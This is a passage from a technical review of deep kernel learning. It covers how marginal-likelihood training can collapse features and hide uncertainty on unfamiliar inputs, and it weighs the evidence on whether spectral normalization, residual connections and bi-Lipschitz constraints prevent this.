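| Random features with a Laplace approximation (SNGP) | D²n in the last epoch, one D³ inversion, D² per prediction | Ordinary cross-entropy training; variance computed in the last epoch | Shrinks towards zero as n grows if the precision is a full sum; also depends on the model's confidence in its training labels |

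## How training can erase the signal

Even an exact GP gives an unfamiliar input a low variance if the network places that input's features among those of the training data. The joint training objective favours making many of the features more alike. For kernels with many parameters, analysis and experiments by Ober and colleagues contradict the claim that the marginal likelihood calibrates the model's complexity automatically, without regularization or cross-validation. They quote this claim from the 2015 paper that gave deep kernel learning (DKL) its name.

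### Data fit and complexity

Up to a constant, the log marginal likelihood for regression is the data fit, −½ yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y, minus the complexity penalty, ½ log|K + s²I|.

Ober and colleagues show that the data fit stops distinguishing between kernels once training has found the best amplitude. Write K = a²C, where C holds the correlations between training points, and s² = a²η, where η is the noise relative to the amplitude. For any fixed C and η, setting the derivative with respect to a² to zero gives

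a² = (1/n) yᵀ(C + ηI)⁻¹y

Substituting this value makes the data fit exactly −n/2, whatever the labels and the network. Any remaining difference between two kernels then appears in the complexity penalty:

(n/2) log a² + ½ log|C + ηI|

Ober and colleagues argue that a² cannot fall much, because a smaller amplitude would worsen the data fit. Training would then reduce the penalty mainly through the second term, for example by correlating the training points.

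With two training points and a relative noise of 0.1, the second term is ½ log(1.21 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the points. It falls from 0.10 at ρ = 0 to −0.46 at ρ = 0.9 and −0.78 at ρ = 1. A flexible network can therefore lower this term by making all the training points look alike.

High correlations also reduce the posterior variance directly. If a new input has a correlation of 0.99 with a large cluster of training points, its posterior variance is at most about 2 percent of a², however unfamiliar the input is.

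### How far the labels protect against this

Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, object that the best a² varies with both the labels and the correlations, as the formula above shows, so the term (n/2) log a² makes the objective depend on data fit again. They also point out that the original argument would apply to any kernel. If only the log-determinant mattered, an ordinary GP would always learn a huge length scale and fit almost straight lines, which does not happen in practice.

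The two-point example supports them. Correlation lowers the full penalty only when the labels are similar. If both labels are 1 and a² takes its best value, the penalty falls from 0 at zero correlation to −1.15 at a correlation of 0.9. If the labels are 1 and −1, it rises from 0 to 1.15.

This weakens the claim that training pushes toward correlating everything, but the danger remains. Suppose there are four training points, two with label 1 and two with label −1, and the relative noise is again 0.1. The table compares three ways a network could arrange their features. Lower values are better.

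| Arrangement of the features | ½ log-determinant of C + ηI | Full penalty with the best a² |
|---|---|---|
| Four uncorrelated points | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| One location per label, uncorrelated with each other | −1.56 | −3.04 |
| All four at one location | −2.75 | 1.86 |

The log-determinant alone is lowest when all four points coincide. The full penalty is lowest when points with the same label coincide and points with different labels stay apart. Preserving any other difference between inputs therefore raises the penalty, even though those differences may be the ones that would identify an unfamiliar input.

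An ordinary kernel can produce the middle arrangement only if the inputs already lie that way, because its length scale stretches or shrinks all distances together, while a network can move each point separately. Ordinary kernels still show a mild form of the bias. Lotfi and colleagues, in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022), fitted an RBF kernel to 100 datasets drawn from a GP with a length scale of 4. The marginal likelihood consistently overestimated the length scale, especially with fewer than 20 data points, and the bias disappeared as the number of points grew.

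### Overfitting on small problems

Ober and colleagues first tested DKL on a regression problem with one input dimension and 200 data points. The feature extractor had hidden layers of 100 and 50 units and produced two features for an RBF kernel. An ordinary GP fitted the data smoothly. DKL produced a jagged curve that extrapolated wildly, and it overfitted more than the same network trained on squared error.

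Across five random starts, the data fit settled near −100 (−n/2), and the complexity penalty accounted for most of the differences in the final objective. The kernel correlations were close to 1 across the input range, and a start that ended with lower correlations also had a worse final marginal likelihood. This is the most direct evidence for their account because it shows the kernel as well as its predictions. It also shows that correlations can be high even when the labels vary. One likely reason is that a GP with little noise can fit different labels through very small differences in the features.

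The next experiments used five regression datasets from the public UCI repository, with 20 training/test splits. The researchers trained DKL either on the full training set at every step or on small batches of 32 or 100 examples. The table gives the objective and the test log-likelihood per data point, and higher is better for both. The last column shows results for a GP with an RBF kernel on the raw inputs.

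| Dataset | Objective, full batch | Objective, small batches | Test log-likelihood, full batch | Test log-likelihood, small batches | Test log-likelihood, ordinary GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.47 | 0.47 | −67.55 | −1.12 | −0.33 |
| Energy | 3.01 | 1.21 | −2.63 | 1.22 | 0.15 |
| Kin40k | 1.41 | 2.62 | 1.33 | 1.73 | 0.33 |
| Power | 0.57 | 0.25 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Protein | −0.32 | −0.35 | −1.86 | −1.29 | −1.00 |

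On every dataset except Kin40k, full-batch training reached a higher objective but a lower test likelihood than small-batch training. For Boston and Energy, part of the gap in the objective may arise because the full-batch value is the exact marginal likelihood, while the small-batch value is the ELBO, a lower bound on it. For Power and Protein, both values are ELBOs with 1,000 inducing points, so this problem does not arise.

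Ober and colleagues also conclude that DKL can overfit more than an ordinary network. With full batches, the test likelihoods support this on Energy, Power and Protein. But the ordinary network did even worse than DKL on Boston, at −132.41, and slightly worse on Kin40k, at 1.17.

### Larger batches on image data

For images, the researchers used CIFAR-10 and UTKFace, a set of 23,708 face photographs where the task is to predict the person's age. They first trained an ordinary ResNet-18, a standard image network, modified to end in 10 features. They then froze the network and fitted only the GP, or continued from there, training the network and the GP jointly. They repeated this with larger batches, increasing the batch size from 100 to 200 images on UTKFace and from 100 to 500 on CIFAR-10. Some runs used data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped and flipped copies of the training images.

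Each cell below gives the value per image with the smaller batch, followed by the value with the larger one.

| Dataset | ELBO, joint training | Test log-likelihood, joint training | Test log-likelihood, frozen features | Test log-likelihood, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 1.03 → 1.43 | −4.74 → −10.43 | −7.55 → −5.36 | −53.72 → −48.48 |
| UTKFace, augmented | 0.14 → 0.45 | −0.76 → −1.55 | −0.92 → −0.63 | −1.22 → −2.72 |
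| CIFAR-10 | 0.00 → 0.00 | −1.13 → −1.45 | −1.14 → −1.07 | −2.30 → −2.88 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | −0.03 → −0.01 | −0.64 → −0.84 | −0.68 → −0.67 | −0.90 → −1.38 |

Larger batches raised the jointly trained model's ELBO in three of the four settings. In the fourth, CIFAR-10 without augmentation, the ELBO was already at its maximum of about zero. The model's test likelihood fell in all four. With the larger batches, frozen features gave a better test likelihood than jointly trained ones in every setting, so training the features on the ELBO hurt test likelihood. The first row is the weakest evidence because its results varied widely across three runs.

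The harm did not show up in accuracy. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, the jointly trained model classified 79 percent of test images correctly with either batch size. On UTKFace without augmentation, the larger batch reduced the typical prediction error but made the predictions far too confident.

Ober and colleagues attribute DKL's practical success to the random variation in small-batch gradients, which they say protects DKL more than it protects ordinary networks. Their image results do not support this comparison well. In three of the four settings, the ordinary network's test likelihood fell more than DKL's when the batch size grew. They also kept the number of gradient steps the same, so larger batches meant more passes through the data, which may itself have increased overfitting.

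For classification, they argue that the classes of an easy dataset soon become well separated. The softmax loss is then near zero, but training can still lower the KL term in the ELBO by making the features more correlated. In a test on 5,000 MNIST digits, they started several models from the same pretrained network and trained them with full batches. Joint training overfitted badly, while a GP on the frozen features had the worst training loss and, by a small margin, the best test accuracy.

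### Averaging over the weights

As a remedy, Ober and colleagues propose treating the network's weights as uncertain too. On the 200-point problem, they sampled the weights and kernel parameters with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for sampling from a posterior distribution, and averaged the predictions. The overfitting disappeared, and the uncertainty outside the data was even wider than that of an ordinary GP.

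Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs gradients over the whole dataset, so the image experiments used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to small-batch training steps so that the successive weights approximate posterior samples. On UTKFace without augmentation, the test log-likelihood rose to 0.42, compared with −4.74 for the jointly trained model without sampling. But an ordinary network with the same sampling reached 0.39, so most of the gain came from the sampling and not from the GP. A GP on 5 frozen features instead of 10 also came close, reaching 0.37 without sampling. On CIFAR-10, sampling improved the log-likelihood only slightly over the pretrained DKL model, from −1.13 to −1.11, and accuracy fell from 79 to 78 percent.

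Sampling adds little to the training time, but prediction needs much more computation and storage. The CIFAR-10 procedure collected 50 sets of weights, all of which have to be stored and run on each new input. Sampling therefore loses the single network pass that makes DKL attractive.

Lotfi and colleagues use a remedy that takes less computation but is less convincing. They train on the conditional marginal likelihood, which scores some of the training data after conditioning on the rest. This improved the test performance of deep kernel learning (DKL) on small regression datasets, but the advantage shrank as the data grew. They acknowledge that it does not cure overfitting caused by ignoring uncertainty about the kernel's parameters. Ober's thesis, *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024), adds that Lotfi and colleagues' runs of 100 gradient steps were far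 too short to compare the optima of the conditional and ordinary marginal likelihoods.

The thesis also explains why weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, has little effect. Smaller weights shrink the feature space, but the GP can shrink its length scale by the same factor, which leaves every kernel value unchanged.

### Feature collapse

Van Amersfoort and colleagues connect the log-determinant to feature collapse, in which clearly different inputs get nearly the same features. If two training inputs have identical features, K has two identical rows, so its determinant is zero. If the learned noise also approaches zero, the log-determinant falls without limit, so they conclude that the marginal likelihood can grow without limit. In practice, the network's limited capacity prevents this.

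Their proof treats the optimal a² as a constant, so the objection by Wilson and colleagues applies here too. With two training points, the objective grows without limit only if the labels are equal, and it falls without limit if they are opposite. Classification datasets contain many pairs with equal labels, so the objective still rewards merging inputs within a class.

The extension to inducing points is less well supported. Van Amersfoort and colleagues rely on the ELBO approaching the marginal likelihood when there are enough inducing points. Ober and colleagues note that the theory behind this covers Gaussian noise and bounded inputs, and that the evidence for other likelihoods is experimental.

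Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate the effect on two moons, a dataset of two interlocking crescents in the plane, one for each class. They plotted the predictive entropy of three models:

- A residual network (one whose layers add their output to their input) with a softmax output was certain everywhere except near the decision boundary.
- A GP on the features of a plain fully connected network was also certain far from the data.
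- DUE, which combines a GP with a constrained residual network, was certain on the crescents and uncertain between and around them.

The two GP models had the same objective but different networks, so the objective does not make collapse inevitable, and the architecture matters at least as much. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the residual connections and the weight constraint, because the plain network had neither.

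### Where unfamiliar inputs land

The log-determinant argument explains why training inputs bunch together, but not why OOD inputs should join them. The marginal likelihood contains only kernel values between training inputs, and the ELBO adds those involving inducing points. A network that maps all inputs close to 0 makes the variance useless, while one that maps training inputs close to 0 and all others close to 100 does not, yet the two score exactly the same.

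When training pulls all the training points close together in feature space, a distant test point may land near them too. This is plausible if the network has learned to ignore whatever distinguishes the test point, since training does not encourage it to preserve information it doesn't need to predict the labels. Ober's thesis treats this result as obvious, but it depends on the network and the data, so it has to be tested by experiment. There is good evidence that it can happen, including a CIFAR-10 and SVHN comparison in which an unconstrained DKL model classified accurately but detected OOD images no better than chance.

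Ordinary softmax networks also bunch their training features, even without a log-determinant in the loss. This is called neural collapse. According to *MahaVar* (2026), late in training the features of each class shrink towards the class mean, the class means spread out at equal and maximal angles, and the classifier in effect picks the nearest mean. The full pattern requires training well beyond zero training error, but the trend appears earlier. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that later theoretical work found this geometry to be a global minimum of the cross-entropy loss under mild conditions. It also describes a further problem, dimensional collapse, in which the features vary along fewer directions, and reports that this is particularly severe when all the training data come from a single domain.

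Features from a frozen pretrained classifier are therefore still bunched together, even though the GP's objective did not shape them. However, neural collapse concerns training inputs of the same class and does not by itself determine where OOD inputs land. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes NeCo, a detector that relies on the observation that OOD features tend to be nearly orthogonal to the subspace containing the training features. Where this holds, an RBF kernel with a suitable length scale would give OOD inputs a high variance even though the training features have collapsed.

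Studies disagree on whether tight clusters help detection. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) finds that stronger neural collapse goes with better OOD detection, because compact, well-separated classes overlap less with OOD inputs. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls features towards their class centre, made detection worse. Both findings could hold if detection depends on how much space is left between the clusters and whether OOD inputs fall there, since tight clusters would then do harm only when OOD inputs land inside them.

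### Recognizing a collapsed model

The easiest sign of overfitting to check is a training likelihood far above the test likelihood. On the Boston dataset, full-batch DKL had a log-likelihood of 2.72 per training point and −67.55 per test point. *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) points out that a deep kernel can overfit even when its complexity penalty is low.

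But a small gap does not rule out collapse, because ordinary test data contain no OOD inputs. *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Lorsung, 2021) describes a related problem with neural linear models, which are DKL with a linear kernel. Standard training can make these models drastically underestimate uncertainty where data are scarce, and a good likelihood on test points from those regions does not show that the model is more uncertain there.

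The kernel correlations k(g(x), g(x′))/a² are more informative. In regression, values near 1 for almost all pairs of training inputs are a warning sign, as in the 200-point problem. In classification, high values within a class are normal, so the pairs to examine are inputs from different classes and training inputs paired with foreign ones.

The most direct test is to compare the posterior variance of inputs known to be foreign, such as images from an unrelated dataset, with that of held-out ordinary inputs. For regression, the comparison should use v(x) without the noise variance s². *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) explains that a large learned noise variance can hide a collapse of the epistemic variance, because the total still looks reasonable.

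If unfamiliar inputs get a low variance, the cause can be narrowed down by checking their correlations with the training data. High correlations mean that the features overlap, while if the correlations are low, the likely cause is the GP approximation, for example badly placed inducing points or random features whose variance has shrunk everywhere. For a pretrained network, running the test on the frozen features before joint training shows whether the overlap was already present in the classifier or arose during joint training.

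## Keeping distances between features meaningful

If training can map unfamiliar inputs to familiar features, one remedy is to restrict the maps a network can learn. Most deep kernel learning (DKL) models built for uncertainty aim for a feature extractor g that is bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it neither shrinks nor stretches distances by more than fixed factors. For every pair of inputs x and x′,

L₁ d(x, x′) ≤ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ d(x, x′)

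Here d is a distance between inputs, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants.

The lower bound prevents feature collapse because it keeps the features of distant inputs apart. The upper bound limits sensitivity to small changes. Without it, a little pixel noise could move a training image's features far enough to give the image a high variance.

The condition turns the earlier bounds on the GP's variance into bounds that depend on distances between inputs. If the nearest training input is at distance r from x, then

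a² − (n a⁴ / s²) exp(−L₁²r² / ℓ²) ≤ v(x) ≤ a² − a⁴ exp(−L₂²r² / ℓ²) / (a² + s²)

The variance is now guaranteed to be high far from the data only if L₁ is above zero. When L₂ is small, the variance is guaranteed to be reduced over a wider neighbourhood of the data.

A GP that learns its length scale can cancel any uniform rescaling of the features, so only the ratio of L₂ to L₁ matters. This partly answers an objection in *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) that a small Lipschitz constant (the factor L₂) worsens collapse by concentrating the features around their mean. The objection is stronger when the length scale is fixed, or when there is an upper bound but no lower one.

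### Gradient penalties

DUQ (Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification) is a classifier that measures how close an input's features are to a learned centre for each class. It approximates the bi-Lipschitz condition by adding a two-sided gradient penalty to the training loss. The penalty grows as the gradient of the output with respect to the input rises above or falls below a fixed target, which discourages the network from being too sensitive to changes in the input or ignoring them.

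The penalty is easy to implement, but it doesn't guarantee that the network meets the constraint, since some violations can remain after training if they allow a better fit. It also acts only at the inputs where it is evaluated during training. DUQ takes the gradient of a single number, the sum of its class scores, so the penalty requires sensitivity in only one direction at each input, while a CIFAR-10 image can change in 3,072 independent directions, one for each pixel value.

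Training is also slow, because the optimizer has to differentiate the gradient a second time, with respect to the weights. In a comparison by van Amersfoort and colleagues, DUQ took 3.5 times as long to run as an ordinary Wide ResNet. They also found that stability and effectiveness depended on the penalty's weight in the loss. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) could not get DUQ to converge on CIFAR-100, although they attribute this to its noisy class centres rather than the penalty.

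*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces DUQ's penalty with a network that has both bounds built in. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, this improved both classification and the detection of two unfamiliar datasets of digits and letters.

### Reversible networks

A reversible network uses only layers whose inputs can be recovered exactly from their outputs, so it cannot give two different inputs the same features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues note that this design can guarantee a bi-Lipschitz map but needs considerably more memory and can be difficult to train. It also cannot reduce the size of its input, so its features for CIFAR-10 would need 3,072 entries, compared with the 640 that DUE uses.

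A reversible feature map can still make distances misleading. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, 0.001y) is reversible but shrinks differences in y a thousandfold. A GP whose length scale suits x would then assign low variance to an unfamiliar input that differs from the training data only in y.

### Residual connections and spectral normalization

SNGP and DUE use a less restrictive design built from residual blocks. Each block computes x + F(x), where F is a small group of layers called the residual branch. The branch can learn to change the input, while the added x carries the original information forward. If F(x) changes more slowly than x, it cannot cancel the changes in x.

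Liu and colleagues express this as a proposition. Suppose the network consists of m residual blocks, all with inputs and outputs of the same dimension, and every branch is α-Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches distances by a factor of at most α. Then the whole network satisfies the bi-Lipschitz condition with

L₁ = (1 − α)ᵐ and L₂ = (1 + α)ᵐ

The proof for one block uses the triangle inequality. Two inputs at distance d have branch outputs at most αd apart. After each input is added to its branch output, the distance is therefore between (1 − α)d and (1 + α)d. Each further block multiplies the bounds by the same factors.

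The proposition allows any α up to and including 1, but the lower bound is positive only when α < 1. At α = 1 the bound is zero. For example, the branch F(x) = −x is 1-Lipschitz, and the block's output x + F(x) is zero for every input.

Even then, the guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With ten blocks and α = 0.5, L₁ is 0.5¹⁰, about 0.001, and L₂ is 1.5¹⁰, about 58. Suppose two ordinary inputs one unit apart end up 58 apart in feature space, and the GP's length scale is also 58. Under the proposition, an unfamiliar input 1,000 units from a training input could still land only one unit from it in feature space, giving a kernel correlation of 0.9999. With α = 0.1, the factors after ten blocks would be 0.35 and 2.6, a much more useful guarantee, but each block could make only small changes.

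These are worst cases, and a trained network may preserve distances much better. But the proposition cannot show that it does.

### Estimating the largest singular value

SNGP and DUE limit α by limiting the spectral norm of each weight matrix W. The spectral norm is W's largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which W can stretch a vector. ReLU units do not stretch distances, so the product of the spectral norms in a branch is an upper bound on its α.

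Computing all the singular values at every training step would take too long, so both methods use power iteration to estimate the largest one:

1. Keep a vector u of length 1 for each weight matrix, starting from random values.
2. Compute WᵀWu and rescale the result to length 1. This becomes the new u.
3. Take the length of Wu as the estimate of the spectral norm.
4. If the estimate exceeds the chosen bound κ, multiply W by κ and divide it by the estimate. Otherwise leave W unchanged.

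Step 2 multiplies the component of u along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction with the largest value soon dominates. For a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1 and a starting vector with two equal entries, the length of Wu is 2.92 before the first iteration and 3.99 after it, close to the true value of 4. Weights change little between training steps, so one iteration per step is usually enough if each step starts from the previous step's u.

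The estimate can be too low but never too high, so the rescaled matrix may slightly exceed the bound. Van Amersfoort and colleagues can apply power iteration exactly to fully connected layers and 1×1 convolutions. For larger convolutions, they use an approximation that adds further error by underestimating the norm. A layer's actual norm can therefore exceed the spectral bound set in a configuration file.

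The method is popular largely because it needs little memory and computation. *Meta Learning Low Rank Covariance Factors for Energy-Based Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), which also combines residual connections with spectral normalization, uses power iteration because it needs less of both than a gradient penalty.

### Batch normalization

SNGP applies spectral normalization to the convolutions but not to batch normalization, which most image networks also use. A batch normalization layer subtracts each channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation and multiplies by a learned scale γ. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest |γ| / √Var over the channels, so a channel with a small variance can greatly amplify differences between inputs.

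Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured these constants in 15 Wide ResNets trained without spectral normalization. The constants reached about 12 in some layers, and 95 percent of the values for individual channels were above 1. Two layers with constants of 12 could multiply a branch's α by 144 in the worst case, however tightly the convolutions were bounded.

DUE therefore extends the constraint to batch normalization by scaling down γ whenever the layer's Lipschitz constant exceeds the bound. This gives the whole network a finite L₂, but a positive L₁ only if the product of the constants in each branch stays below 1.

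### Where practice leaves the theorem

The bounds people use are far too loose for that. DUE sets κ to 3. A branch with two convolutions at this limit can have an α of 9, even before counting batch normalization, and the proposition then gives no lower bound. The upper bound for the 12 blocks of DUE's Wide ResNet would be at least 10¹², which is too large to be useful. In a benchmark of uncertainty methods, *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) runs SNGP with a bound of 6 and one power iteration per update. Two layers at that limit allow an α of 36.

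Smaller bounds would not restore the guarantee, because image networks also reduce the number of dimensions. A continuous map from 3,072 pixel values to 640 features must send some different inputs to the same point, so L₁ is zero over the space of all possible images. It can be positive only on a smaller set, such as realistic photographs, and spectral normalization does not ensure that it is. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that the downsampling steps are not bi-Lipschitz and that DUE's uncertainty is therefore not guaranteed to be correct.

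Liu and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Smith and colleagues, which concluded that, under mild assumptions, residual networks that downsample approximately preserve distances in the low-frequency part of an image. This part contains broad shapes and shading but not fine texture. A network could therefore still give an unfamiliar input nearly the same features as training data if the input differs from that data mainly in fine texture.

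In other models, the lower bound is assumed rather than enforced. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header and its application to resolve semantically proximal classification* (2026) adds two spectrally normalized layers to a pretrained vision transformer. These layers enforce an upper bound, but the lower bound depends on the assumption that pretraining has kept the transformer's features from collapsing.

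In practice, then, a loose spectral bound acts as a regularizer that prevents extreme stretching. Whether it improves uncertainty is a question for experiments.

### DUE's ablation and its confound

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested the constraint by training SV-DKL and GPDNN on CIFAR-10 with two feature extractors and using predictive entropy to detect SVHN images.

| Model | AUROC, unconstrained | AUROC, constrained | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, constrained |
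|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.498 | 0.959 | 93.6% | 95.7% |
| GPDNN | 0.876 | 0.958 | 93.7% | 95.6% |

These are large improvements, but the experiment cannot show that spectral normalization caused them. The unconstrained models used VGG-19, an older convolutional network without residual connections, while the constrained models used a Wide ResNet with spectral normalization. The two groups therefore differ in general design and residual connections as well as in the weight constraint.

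Another result from the same paper suggests that the network mattered a lot. An ordinary Wide ResNet with a softmax output and no spectral normalization reached an AUROC of 0.932, well above either DKL model on VGG-19. The comparison does not include a DKL model on an unconstrained Wide ResNet.

### Ablations that keep the architecture fixed

Liu and colleagues ran the corresponding test for SNGP. They trained the same network with and without spectral normalization, and with either a softmax or a GP output. They also tried a GP output with DUQ's gradient penalty. They used Wide ResNets for images and BERT, a pretrained transformer, for language. They trained BERT on CLINC, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant, including some for services the assistant doesn't support. All values below are AUROCs.

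| Training data and OOD data | Softmax | Softmax, spectral norm. | GP | GP, spectral norm. (SNGP) | GP, gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.777 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.798 | 0.789 |
| CLINC, unsupported requests | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 | – |

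On images, the GP output accounts for nearly all of SNGP's advantage over the softmax network. Adding spectral normalization to the GP changed the AUROC by −0.004 to +0.011, less than the reported variation of about 0.02 between runs. The gradient penalty made detection worse in all four image tests.

The language result is more favourable to spectral normalization, which raised the GP model's AUROC from 0.941 to 0.969 and reduced its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.075 to 0.014. This may be because distances inside a pretrained language model already carry some meaning, so preserving them helps more.

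Spectral normalization also made a clear difference on toy data. Liu and colleagues used a 12-layer residual network with a GP output on two moons and a similar dataset of two ovals. The uncertainty still depended strongly on distance from the decision boundary until they added spectral normalization, which made it resemble the uncertainty of an exact GP on the raw inputs. These results are weak evidence about photographs because the datasets suit the theorem unusually well. Straight-line distance in the plane is meaningful, and the network expands the two input dimensions to 128 instead of compressing them.

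SNGP's ablation also doesn't cover models such as DUE, because SNGP trains on cross-entropy and so avoids the pressure towards correlated features that the marginal likelihood creates. Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) come closer to testing this case in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*. They tested DUE and a density-based model, NatPN, on a ResNet-18 with no constraint, with residual connections, and with the full bi-Lipschitz constraint. The constraint reduced feature collapse, but they attribute most of the reduction to the residual connections. OOD detection improved on simple tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of medical tissue images.

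They also found that the constraint reduced accuracy on shifted versions of the training data, where the classes stay the same but the images change. One test used a network trained on ordinary digits to classify coloured ones. Colour is irrelevant to which digit an image shows, but a network that must preserve distances has to represent it. This helps with detecting unusual colours, but it made the coloured digits harder to classify.

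Better pretraining had a larger and more consistent effect in the same study. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, DUE's average AUROC over five OOD datasets was 0.817 after pretraining on CIFAR-100 and 0.902 after pretraining on ImageNet. Accuracy also rose from 76.4 to 82.4 percent.

Results for models without a GP are similar. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) presents DDU, which measures the density of training features around an input and uses the same constraint to prevent collapse. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) reports that spectral normalization made little difference in DDU's own ablation, and finds the same for its own method. For a single ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a bound of 3 changed the AUROC on SVHN from 0.945 to 0.941 and on CIFAR-100 from 0.8839 to 0.8843.

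The constraint may help more when the original network has no residual connections. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) adds spectral normalization and a residual connection to a small convolutional network trained on five of the CIFAR-10 classes. Together, the two changes raised one ensemble's AUROC on SVHN from 0.544 to 0.628. A score computed without labels still ranked SVHN images as more familiar than the training classes.

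Postels and colleagues varied the strength of the constraint in small fully connected networks trained on MNIST. They rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees and measured how well each model's uncertainty separated correct predictions from errors. For DUQ, stronger penalties went with worse separation (correlation −0.83). The correlations for SNGP and DDU were weaker, at 0.58 and 0.30 in absolute value. Results for OOD detection were similar. They conclude that the strength of bi-Lipschitz regularization does not reliably predict the quality of the uncertainty.

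The reason could be that the constraint fails to preserve distances, or that preserving them does not help. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz et al., 2026) provides evidence for the second explanation. It compared spectral normalization with a weight-decay control in eight methods, using tabular regression data with artificial targets so that the correct uncertainty could be computed. Spectral normalization preserved distances better in all eight methods, but it did not improve the uncertainty estimates of deep ensembles or dropout, and it worsened those of SWAG, which samples networks from around the end of a training run. None of these three methods computes uncertainty from distances between features, so the result does not rule out a benefit for GPs. SNGP was among the most accurate methods across the whole benchmark.

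The evidence for using a residual network and a GP output is stronger than the evidence for adding spectral normalization. For image models that already have residual connections, the expected gain in OOD detection from spectral normalization is close to zero, but it takes little computation and may help on other kinds of data.

### Pixel distance is not meaning

Spectral normalization limits how much the network can stretch Euclidean distances, which for images are based on pixel-by-pixel differences. Postels and colleagues raise the more basic objection that this choice of d is not meaningful for images, and they suggest that this is why stronger regularization did not reliably help.

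A network that preserved distances perfectly would contribute nothing. If ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ = L‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs, the deep kernel would be identical to an RBF kernel on raw pixels with length scale ℓ/L, because an RBF kernel depends only on distances. A photograph shifted by a few pixels would again look unfamiliar. A useful feature extractor therefore has to shrink some pixel differences and enlarge others.

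In the 2020 version of their work, Liu and colleagues reply that the two bounds usually lead a network to preserve meaningful distances rather than pixel distances. They argue that the upper bound protects against meaningless perturbations and the lower bound keeps the network from ignoring meaningful changes. But the bounds depend only on the size of a change, so they can be the same for a shift of the whole image and the appearance of a new object if both have the same pixel distance. Their theory allows d to be any suitable distance, but limiting the spectral norm of the weights controls only the Euclidean one.

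Their later reply, in the journal version, is more convincing. They write that strict preservation is "both impossible and likely undesirable", because networks reduce dimension and because a very tight bound pushes each block towards copying its input. They aim only for approximate preservation. Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, add that a loosely constrained network can still learn a space with more meaningful distances, and that training encourages this because it improves the network's predictions.

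This explains why constrained networks can still classify well, but most of the guarantee is lost. A looser bound lets the network discard more of the differences between inputs. The incentive also applies only to differences that help predict the training labels. A classifier trained on cats and dogs, for example, may gain nothing from features that separate both from rabbits.

### Choosing the bound

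Van Amersfoort and colleagues set DUE's bound to 3, the tightest constraint that did not significantly reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues likewise tune the bound on validation data. Choosing the bound this way requires no OOD data.

A practitioner can choose the spectral normalization bound by training the network without normalization and then with successively lower bounds, such as 6, 3 and 1. Each setting needs several random seeds, since accuracy also varies between otherwise identical runs. The best choice is the lowest bound whose accuracy stays within that variation. If the system will classify shifted inputs, the validation data should include some, because the harm that Charpentier and colleagues found may not appear on ordinary images.

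It also helps to record how often each layer's estimated norm exceeds the bound during training. If it almost never does, the constraint is inactive and the model is effectively unconstrained.

A drop in accuracy can show that a bound is too strict, but a network can be accurate even if its features have collapsed. In *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty*, two small networks perform equally well on two moons, although one gives both classes strongly correlated features. After using accuracy to narrow the options, one can compare the variance on held-out inputs with the variance on deliberately unfamiliar ones, both with and without the constraint. If the constraint doesn't widen the gap, the simpler unconstrained network is the better choice.

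## Choosing the score: variance, entropy or adjusted confidence

A classifier with a Gaussian process (GP) output can give several uncertainty scores for the same input, and papers on "GP uncertainty" often report a score other than the posterior variance. Bradshaw and colleagues report GPDNN's predictive entropy, which is the entropy of its class probabilities. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also use predictive entropy for DUE and every other model in their CIFAR-10 comparison except DUQ. DUE's AUROC of 0.958 therefore measures how well entropy, rather than variance, detects SVHN images. Liu and colleagues use the variance to lower SNGP's largest class probability, then rank inputs by that adjusted probability.

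*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) distinguishes the method that produces a predictive distribution from the measure that summarizes it. The distinction matters because two scores computed from the same GP can rank the same inputs differently.

### Four scores from one posterior

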